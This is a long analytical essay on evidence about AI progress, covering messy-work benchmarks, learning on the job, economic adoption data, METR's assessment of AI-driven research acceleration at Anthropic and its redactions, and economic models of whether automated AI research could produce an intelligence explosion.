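Models improved much faster at the cleaner work if progress is measured in percentage points, but much faster at the messier work if it is measured by the ratio of scores. Measuring the change in odds again shows faster progress at the cleaner work. All three measures are reasonable, and the data don't show which is right. GDPval's change of graders makes the comparison even rougher.

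Human working time, METR's unit for time horizons, only works for tasks with a definite end and a score. Agents' Last Exam, which the computer scientist Dawn Song announced in 2026, turns messy projects from 55 occupations into such tasks. According to *AI #172*, each task comes from a project that a human expert had completed, converted so that a program can grade it objectively. The conversion makes the results reproducible, but it removes some of what made the work messy, because someone must define a good result in advance. The work in the AI Village and the café stays messy, but nobody can repeat it hundreds of times under the same conditions.

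The published evidence is consistent with AI's performance on messy work lagging its performance on clean work by a year or two, or by decades. Wiblin considers the length of this lag one of the most important open questions for forecasting AI's effects.

### Learning on the job

A deeper version of the objection is that present systems learn too inefficiently to become general, however much companies train them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another AI company, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A teenager learns to drive in tens of hours without anyone scoring each action, whereas a model needs vast amounts of practice and can still fail when the task changes slightly.

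Patel had made a related argument that June, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, notice their own failures and improve with practice. A model typically starts each session with only what it learned in training and whatever notes somebody has given it. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing written instructions to the next, who has never touched the instrument.

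Hong and colleagues list picking up patterns from examples among AI's weaknesses, and some of Epoch's results fit this description. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. Even software work becomes difficult for AI when it depends on a company's own practices. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested models on private code from real businesses, with tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. Fable 5.1 had the best score, 38.8%, though the test had only ten tasks.

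One reply is that inefficient learning may be good enough, because a company can pay once to train a model and then run a million copies, while a person's training benefits only that person. If the company gathers practice material for every common occupation, each copy could start work with more experience than any human employee, even if the model needed 10,000 times as much practice as a person to learn the job. This works better for skills that thousands of workplaces share than for knowledge that exists in only one office, such as which client always pays late. A model would need good notes, a long memory or some way to keep learning after its release to handle that kind of knowledge.

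The other reply is that models already cope with some unfamiliar things. Examples include their rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3's games and on Slay the Spire, a strategy game that takes long planning. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to finish Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. The game is nearly a decade old, so models may have trained on a lot of writing about it. Epoch therefore also tried the sequel, released in 2026. At the sequel's hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs and top human players won about 95%, compared with 17% and 85% at the original's hardest setting. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, but a model that relied only on what it had seen in training should have done badly there.

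The objection is stronger against AGI arriving in 2027 than in the 2030s. In the same interview, Sutskever said he expected a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years.

### Soaring revenue, ordinary productivity

If AI could already do most jobs, companies would presumably be using it to do them, and the effects would show up in economic data. The main figures are below.

| Measure | Latest figure | Direction |
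|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's annualised revenue | $47 billion (May 2026) | Combined revenue with OpenAI growing at 700% a year over six months |
| US businesses using AI | 25% (reported December 2026) | Rising gradually |
| US employees using AI at work every day | 16% (third quarter of 2026) | |
| US output per hour worked | 2.1% higher than a year earlier (third quarter of 2026) | Low end of its range over two years |
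| Companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% (August 2026) | Flat |

The revenue figures are Wiblin's. The share of businesses comes from the Census Bureau, as reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, and the share of employees comes from Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*. The productivity figure is from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the profit figure is from McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*.

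The first row and the last three conflict less than they seem to. The world economy produces well over $100 trillion a year. Wiblin expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $200 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, which would be less than 0.2% of that. AI use is also light in most industries and heavy in a few. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, according to the Census figures. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that AI's effect is very uneven across the economy and will become more so, because many tasks already aren't worth the price of the best model.

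Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, regards AI revenue as the most direct evidence for shorter AGI timelines. People who pay for a tool and use it daily are unlikely to be badly wrong about its value, whereas investors can be caught up in a bubble. Very long timelines would require revenue growth to slow dramatically, and Schubert thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who predicts such a slowdown. The price of computing also suggests that demand is real. Renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, cost 50% more in mid-2026 than in December 2025, even though newer chips were far better and the world's supply of computing power was growing fast.

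Yarrow Bouchard, replying to Schubert, objects that useful but narrow AI could earn the same revenue, and that a trend without a causal explanation can't be extended at will. For example, The Economist once plotted the number of blades on razors to predict when a 14-bladed one would arrive. Bouchard has the stronger argument here. At the pace of early 2026, Anthropic's revenue would equal the world's output in early 2028, so growth must slow soon whether or not AGI is near, and the trend can't show when. Revenue does refute the old claim that AI is a toy. It also pays for the chips and research that further progress needs, which is a limited causal reason to expect progress to continue.

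### Why adoption may be slow whatever AI can do

*AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known argument that AI will change the economy slowly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, deciding to use those products, and reorganising work around them. A breakthrough speeds up only the invention. Products for risky settings need testing in real use, and each increase in scale uncovers new failures. Businesses then have to change their procedures, train staff and settle who is liable for mistakes, as factories had to change their layout before electricity made them more productive. On this view, the economic effects will take decades even if progress on benchmarks is as fast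 as anyone claims.

They later wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025) with Kokotajlo and other forecasters from the AI Futures Project. Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI built and deployed in the near future would not be one. They also agreed that strong AGI might not arrive this decade. Much of their remaining disagreement is about whether it is close.

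The analogy with electricity is weakest for that kind of system, because an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around itself. An AI that could read a company's files, ask its staff questions and learn their procedures would do much of the work of its own adoption. Laws, liability and the need to earn customers' trust would still slow adoption, more in a hospital than in a software firm. Epoch's tests show that today's models can't yet do that work reliably, so the slow path describes the present well, but how long it will last is unknown.

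Epoch's results also suggest why productivity might change little as models go from meeting 30% of a task's requirements to 90%, and then a good deal as they approach 100%. A person still has to find and fix the faults in a report that meets 65% of the requirements, so using the model may save little time. Once a model reliably meets all of them, as with Epoch's basic charts, the person can hand over the whole task.

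Ordinary productivity figures are therefore strong evidence against the claim that AGI has already widely changed the economy, but only weak evidence against the claim that it will arrive within two years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that growth as ordinary as 2.1% had a 5% chance of occurring in an economy that AGI had already widely changed, and a 60% chance in one that it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is 5/60, or 1/12, so someone who had given the first claim a 20% chance should lower that to about 2%. If the second claim is true, today's companies would still be using today's unreliable models, so ordinary growth might have a 50% chance, compared with 60% if the claim is false. The ratio is 5/6, and a belief of 20% falls only to about 17%.

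Many economists would put the second ratio even closer to 1. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey that Schubert discusses, economists were asked to imagine that by 2030 AI would outperform top people in research, coding and leadership and handle nearly all physical tasks. They still projected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050. Schubert suspects that they hadn't fully absorbed the scenario. But if they are right, even the arrival of AGI would be hard to see in growth figures for years. Growth figures are even less useful for detecting AI that automates research inside a few AI companies, since that could happen before most other businesses had changed at all.

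## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Economic statistics can't show whether AI is speeding up research inside a few companies, so outsiders depend largely on what those companies disclose. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the code the company added in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct Claude and review its work instead of writing code line by line.

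Research involves much more than writing code. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate is more relevant to whether AI is speeding up research than measures of coding alone, but it relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models and doesn't show how much longer the same work would have taken with people in charge.

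### OpenAI's pretraining record

On 22 November OpenAI released a different kind of evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its record of pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the correct next piece a probability of $p$, the loss on that piece is $-\ln p$. A model that always gives the correct piece a 25% chance has a loss of 1.39, and one that always gives it a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code.

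In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from these data that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to computing power, would suggest a slowdown. For example, if each tenfold increase in computing power removes a tenth of the loss that training can still remove, that removable loss falls from 1 to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.73, so each increase lowers it by less than the one before.

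If computing power alone had sped up the fall in loss sevenfold, OpenAI would have had to add it far faster than before. Better methods or training data are more likely explanations, but the loss record can't show whether people or AI found them. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests the company expects most of AI's contribution to come later.

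If AI wrote much of the code used as test text, newer models may also predict it well partly because it resembles their own writing. And a loss that falls seven times faster doesn't mean that ability grows seven times faster, because a given drop in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in ability.

### More code, faster workers, faster progress

Anthropic warns against treating lines of code as a measure of productivity. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before AI, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". One quarter later the figure was over 45 times. The two baselines differ slightly, but if code measured output, an engineer's output would have grown more than fivefold in about three months. It is more likely that code became much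 easier to produce.

Some of the extra code may not be worth keeping. In March 2026, METR's *Notes*, a collection of informal research updates, described a check of AI agents' code that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. Maintainers of the software projects involved would have rejected roughly half of it.

Even good code speeds up only the part of a job that involves coding. Suppose a researcher spends half the day on code and AI makes that half eight times faster. The whole job then goes

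$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/8} \approx 1.8 \text{ times as fast.}$$

If AI makes the coding 45 times faster, the work as a whole goes 1.96 times faster. No improvement in coding can push that past 2, because the other half of the work is no faster and now takes up nearly all the time.

This calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, and they don't. One Anthropic researcher told METR that staff sometimes didn't test an idea if it needed a day or two of programming, but that with AI's help they now test many more. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues reject, allows for such changes and concludes that the eightfold figure implies coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. For example, if research depends equally on code and on everything else, so that output is the square root of code times the square root of everything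 else, eight times the code gives $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, times the research.

The conclusion depends on each line being as useful and as concise as it was before 2025, and Anthropic doesn't believe that. A commenter on Kwa's post also objected that a team may test ideas faster and still find good ones about as often as before. The discussion also covers the opposite extreme, in which coding and other work help only in fixed proportions. In that case, a researcher who used to split the day evenly between the two could at most double the amount of useful code. Since Anthropic's engineers produce far more than double, either they have found ways to replace other work with code, or much of the code is surplus.

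Forecasters use "uplift" to mean how much faster a person or team works with AI than without it. A company whose researchers have a threefold uplift won't necessarily improve its models three times as fast. Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power, and an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for chips.

### Attempts to measure uplift

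METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measurement of uplift, but it is now mainly of historical interest. It covered 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for about five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

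Models have improved so much since early 2025 that the 19% figure is out of date. The programmers' misjudgment is still relevant because it shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools but ran into a selection problem, which it explained in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Some programmers wouldn't join because they didn't want to do half of their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both margins of error included zero.

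The missing tasks probably made AI look less useful than it was. For example, AI might halve the time a programmer needs for four out of ten tasks and make no difference to the other six. If the programmer keeps those four out of the trial, it will show no effect. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured, but couldn't say by how much.

Surveys avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI, but they measure what people believe. METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers and Anthropic's polls of its own staff both have this weakness. When Anthropic cited a staff survey in a risk report early that year, METR (2026) considered the survey weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

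Staff may also mean different things when they say AI multiplies their productivity. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, sets out a demanding interpretation of a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos. AI would have to help Anthropic as much as if every technical employee worked four times as fast without AI, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood thought that very unlikely. A programmer who answers "four times" may only mean that the last few coding tasks went four times as fast.

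By October 2026 the staff's own estimate had risen to 12. It came from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Because uplift is hard to measure and to translate into progress, METR also tried measuring progress directly. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

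The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They also saw measurements from two stages of training, the company's own analyses of how much AI was speeding it up, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use the company's models for free, mostly for analysing data. METR runs on donations, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

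*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, but could refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask for or get a chance to try the unreleased models itself. It controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence it could publish.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and someone can grade the result. METR's uncertainty about this estimate was wide.

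| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark analysis with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 times |

The benchmark estimates come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR calls AECI. A figure of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at the old pace, in the year from October 2025. This finding rests partly on unreleased models. METR dated each by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so the trend didn't depend on when the company launched products. The unreleased models make it much harder to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace otherwise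 stayed the same. Mowshowitz points out that one could argue this from the public models alone.

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of which models to include, and it assumes a particular spread of difficulty across tasks. The index has no external unit, so stretching or compressing the top of the scale changes how large recent gains look. When METR varied the assumption about difficulty, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

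METR says the lower figure of 1.4 could mean either that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR's overall judgment also drew on other evidence, most of which it couldn't publish. Without that evidence, a reader can fairly conclude that Anthropic has probably sped up, but can't tell from the published benchmark analysis whether its pace has risen by a third or doubled.

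On the second question, METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%, but stressed that this was a subjective judgment. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have worked about 1.2 times as fast as before without the additional help from AI. The company was already getting some help from AI in the earlier period, so its earlier pace was not that of people working without AI.

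Anthropic has a safety threshold at about this level. It is met when progress is twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July.

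### What a doubling implies about the researchers

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version.

Models improve mainly because companies train them with more computing power and researchers find methods that get more out of the same computing power. If the supply of computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to provide all of the acceleration. Suppose each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four, better methods would have to contribute three units, three times as many as before, because computing power would still contribute one.

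Researchers, in turn, need computing power for their experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power matter equally:

$$\text{research output} = \sqrt{\text{labour}} \times \sqrt{\text{computing power for experiments}}.$$

To triple the output without extra computing power, a company needs $3^2 = 9$ times the labour. Cotra allows for other causes of some of the acceleration and estimates four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for today is 10.

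That is surprisingly close to the 12 from the Slack polls, but the agreement isn't strong evidence. Applying the same simple assumptions to METR's whole range shows that small changes in the first number lead to very large changes in the last.

| Overall pace of progress | How much faster methods must improve | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
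| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

Almost any figure the staff might have reported would have fallen somewhere in that last column. The result also depends on giving labour and computing power equal weight. If labour accounts for two thirds of research output, tripling the output takes about five times the labour, and if it accounts for one third, it takes 27 times. Cotra is right that doubling progress requires more than doubling labour when labour is only one of several inputs, but the argument doesn't establish whether Anthropic's researchers have sped up 3 times or 20 times.

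The calculation also assumes that each point on the index represents the same proportional gain in computing power or its equivalent. This may be its weakest assumption, since METR's estimate changes so much with the scale.

### What Anthropic redacted

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR reported that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions.

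METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It found some of the redactions hard even to describe clearly without revealing what they covered. Readers of the public version have identified several gaps:

- Most of the evidence for acceleration beyond the AECI analysis is missing, according to Cotra.
- So are METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause.
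- Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, the things that might stop research from speeding up further. METR's published conclusion is that it saw none that would.

The full evidence would not settle everything either. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it all. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

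Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the executive responsible for its safety policy on scaling up AI, replied to the assessment in a public post, which the Associated Press reported and Brinsa quotes. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

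METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. It said that the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, answered on 4 December that Anthropic "broadly" agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

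Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because a detailed account of which parts of research AI speeds up most, and how, would be useful to any competitor. But the same reason could justify redacting almost anything important in the assessment, and readers can't check whether it applies to each redaction. They can still test METR's conclusion against the other explanations for faster progress.

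### Hiring, bigger models and other explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that Anthropic hired more people. One of its researchers told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. METR had the staff numbers and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though outsiders can't repeat that comparison. Anthropic was already growing in the earlier period, so only growth beyond the old trend counts. For hiring alone to explain a doubling, on Cotra's simple assumptions, the company would need nine times the labour that the old trend would have given it. In practice it might need even more, since ten people seldom get ten times as much done as one. If the true acceleration is only 1.3 times, it would need 2.6 times the labour, and hiring plus modest help from AI becomes a reasonable explanation.

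A larger model could have produced a one-off jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the preview version of Claude Mythos, suggests that Anthropic may have used more computing power on the model than its usual trend implies. Leaked information described a new tier of models larger than the company's Opus models. If Anthropic did use more computing power than usual, progress might slow again once computing power returned to its trend.

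It takes time to tell a one-time jump from a lasting change in the pace of progress. Suppose a company normally gains 14 points a year on an index, and a much larger model adds 12 points once. The company gains 26 points that year, nearly twice the usual number, and then goes back to gaining 14. METR considered a lasting change more plausible because newer unreleased models continued the faster trend after Mythos. It also confidently ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the explanation. These are good reasons to doubt that one large model explains everything, but Anthropic's faster period is only a year old, and a few strong models have a large influence on any trend that short.

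Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR acknowledged that this could make the later increase look larger than it was. If the earlier rate was a quarter below the company's normal rate, then 1.9 times that rate is only about 1.4 times the normal one. This objection is hard to dismiss because it applies even if the data are accurate.

Progress could look faster than it is if companies tune their models to benchmarks by training them on problems that resemble the tests. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Anthropic tunes more heavily to the benchmarks it uses internally, which would give its models higher scores on its own index than on Epoch AI's. METR, however, has suggested that Anthropic tunes less than its competitors. Claude Fable 5.2 also got a record score on Epoch AI's index in November, ahead of the earlier trend, so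 the improvement isn't confined to Anthropic's measurements. Tuning to public benchmarks could still inflate scores on both indexes.

OpenAI's falling loss makes it less likely that METR's finding is a quirk of Anthropic's index, because the loss data come from another company and measure prediction instead of test scores. However, OpenAI too may have had a run of good ideas or built a much larger model.

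The dates give the clearest limit on how much of the acceleration AI can explain. Anthropic's acceleration began in October 2025, but the company estimates that Claude led less than 1% of its research in February 2026. AI-led research therefore can't have caused the first months of the acceleration, though models can also help a great deal by writing code or running experiments that a person has planned. METR likewise judged that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI became the main cause only later.

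That account fits the rapid rise in Claude's share of the work between February and August, but the rise doesn't prove it, because a company can hand more work to AI without finishing any sooner. To show that AI became the main cause, METR would need to compare AI's contribution with those of people, computing power and new ideas over the same months. METR concluded that AI did become the main cause, but its reasons are among the parts that Anthropic redacted.

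## Would faster AI research lead to runaway improvement?

If AI has already doubled a company's pace of progress, it might double it again, or the easy gains might run out and the pace fall back. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that the improvement would continue. He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design one better than itself, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

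The conclusion also requires that a gain in intelligence bring at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, a premise the philosopher David Chalmers made explicit in 2010. Suppose each machine designs a successor that is 10% better. After 50 generations, the machines are about 117 times as good as the first. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Most of the debate since 2010 has been about whether Chalmers's premise is true.

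### Two exponents

Economists approach the question with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, gives a version for software:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}.$$

The left side is the growth rate of $A$, the quality of the software. $L$ is research effort, and $\theta$ is a constant that sets the overall pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures $A$ by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700, so on that measure $A$ rose 700-fold.

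The exponent $\lambda$ is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls $\lambda$ the "stepping-on-toes parameter". The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

When people do the research, a company can raise $L$ only by hiring. If AI does it, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so $L$ rises in proportion to $A$. The growth rate is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, and growth speeds up only if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. The table shows two cases, both with $\lambda = 0.6$.

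| Each time $A$ doubles | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of twice as many researchers | +52% | +52% |
| Effect of harder ideas | −29% | −43% |
| Net change in the growth rate | +7% | −13% |
| Growth rate after ten doublings | 2 times the original | a quarter of the original |

Ideas get harder to find whether or not improvement runs away, so diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion. The outcome depends on whether the growing workforce outweighs them.

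Even above the threshold, the explosion can be slow. By one common estimate, software efficiency triples every year, or doubles about every eight months. With $\beta = 0.5$, each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before. If the first takes eight months, the infinite series of doublings takes about ten years. Progress would almost certainly have reached a physical limit by then.

### Chips for experiments

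So far, research effort here has meant only labour, but AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimates that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

If labour and experiments matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation of researchers' uplift, and the number of chips is fixed, doubling the workforce multiplies research effort by only $\sqrt{2}$. In the case with $\beta = 0.5$, the exponent on $A$ then falls from $0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$ to $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$, so growth slows by 13% with each doubling of $A$ instead of speeding up by 7%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives labour a weight of 0.7, based on its share of research spending in general, and with that weight growth slows by about 5% per doubling.

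Chips also determine how large the initial jump would be when AI research is automated. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading company's computing power could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, whereas such companies employ thousands of people. In the less favourable case, $\beta = 0.8$, if the workforce grows 1,000-fold and only labour matters, the software doubles six times in about five weeks, compared with four years at the old pace. If chips matter equally and their number is fixed, the six doublings take about 20 months, by which time the pace is back to where it started. So even a process that is bound to slow down could begin with a burst of very fast progress, and a shortage of chips would do a lot to prevent that burst.

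Equal weights are only an assumption. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is high, a company short of chips can compensate by putting more labour into choosing which experiments to run. If it is zero, labour and chips are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries, and a million extra researchers with no extra chips would add nothing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate $\sigma$ with two models and got opposite answers. In their baseline model, labour and computing power were strong substitutes. In the other, which assumes that experiments must grow along with the largest models, $\sigma$ was about zero.

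The main question is therefore how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. More efficient software reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of any given size, so if small experiments are informative, researchers can learn more each year from a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. But Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses advances that help only at large scale. One is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which an AI researcher limited to small experiments could have tested and rejected.

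Some processes also take time however many researchers there are. A long training run, for example, can last three months or more. And AI will probably automate some parts of the work before others. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. The robot picks quickly at first, but it needs to reach higher to continue. The parts of the work that AI can't improve limit the total gain, as they do when AI speeds up only a researcher's coding.

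An explosion could also be narrow. AI might rapidly get better at finding more efficient algorithms, a task where a computer can check the result, without getting much better at running a café. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term than one across all abilities.

### Estimates of the threshold

Researchers usually report the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$, which is above 1 when growth would speed up. In the two cases above, $r$ is 1.2 and 0.75. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimated $r$ for five kinds of software.

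| Software | Estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Computer vision | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within limits) | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 1.3 to 6.9 |

The ranges are 90% intervals. Chess has the best data and falls below the threshold, while three of the other four ranges include 1. The researchers warn that the model behind such estimates may be wrong, and that even if it is right, the results depend on its input assumptions. Chess engines may also be a poor guide to language models. Ho and Whitfill later found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, and Chan and colleagues use these estimates. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, sets the ratio at 1.25 but allows its version of $\beta$ to vary by about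 a factor of ten.

A simpler method shows why estimates of $r$ are so uncertain. When progress is steady, $r$ equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, which gives 1. But published estimates of efficiency growth range from about 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on the method and on which parts of training they cover. If effort still triples, 2.5-fold growth gives $\ln 2.5/\ln 3 \approx 0.8$ and tenfold growth gives 2.1, so the public data can't show whether AI research is above or below the threshold of 1.

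Chan and colleagues calculate that if $r$ stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, with no other bottlenecks, progress would be ten times faster within about 18 months. That doesn't follow from $r$ alone. If $\lambda = 0.6$ and the first doubling takes eight months, a tenfold speed-up takes about nine years with an $r$ of 1.2 and more than three years with an $r$ of 1.9. For it to take only 18 months, progress must start much faster than it is today or $\lambda$ must be higher. Full automation might well provide the faster start, if there are enough chips.

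Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how close today's AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration, one that would continue without any growth in staff or computing power. They found that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points. If Anthropic staff's reported fourfold uplift is right, the gain per point was

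$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 9\%.$$

That is below the threshold, even though the fourfold figure is probably too high. But it is an average over a period when each point was probably becoming more valuable, so the latest gains could be larger. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical, concluding that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Writing in September, Naam saw no sign of a runaway acceleration. METR found weeks later that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, which weakens that part of the case but doesn't refute the rest. A doubling doesn't prove that an explosion has begun, because a large enough workforce of AI researchers can double the pace of progress even when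 $\lambda$ is less than $\beta$.

### Thorstad's objections

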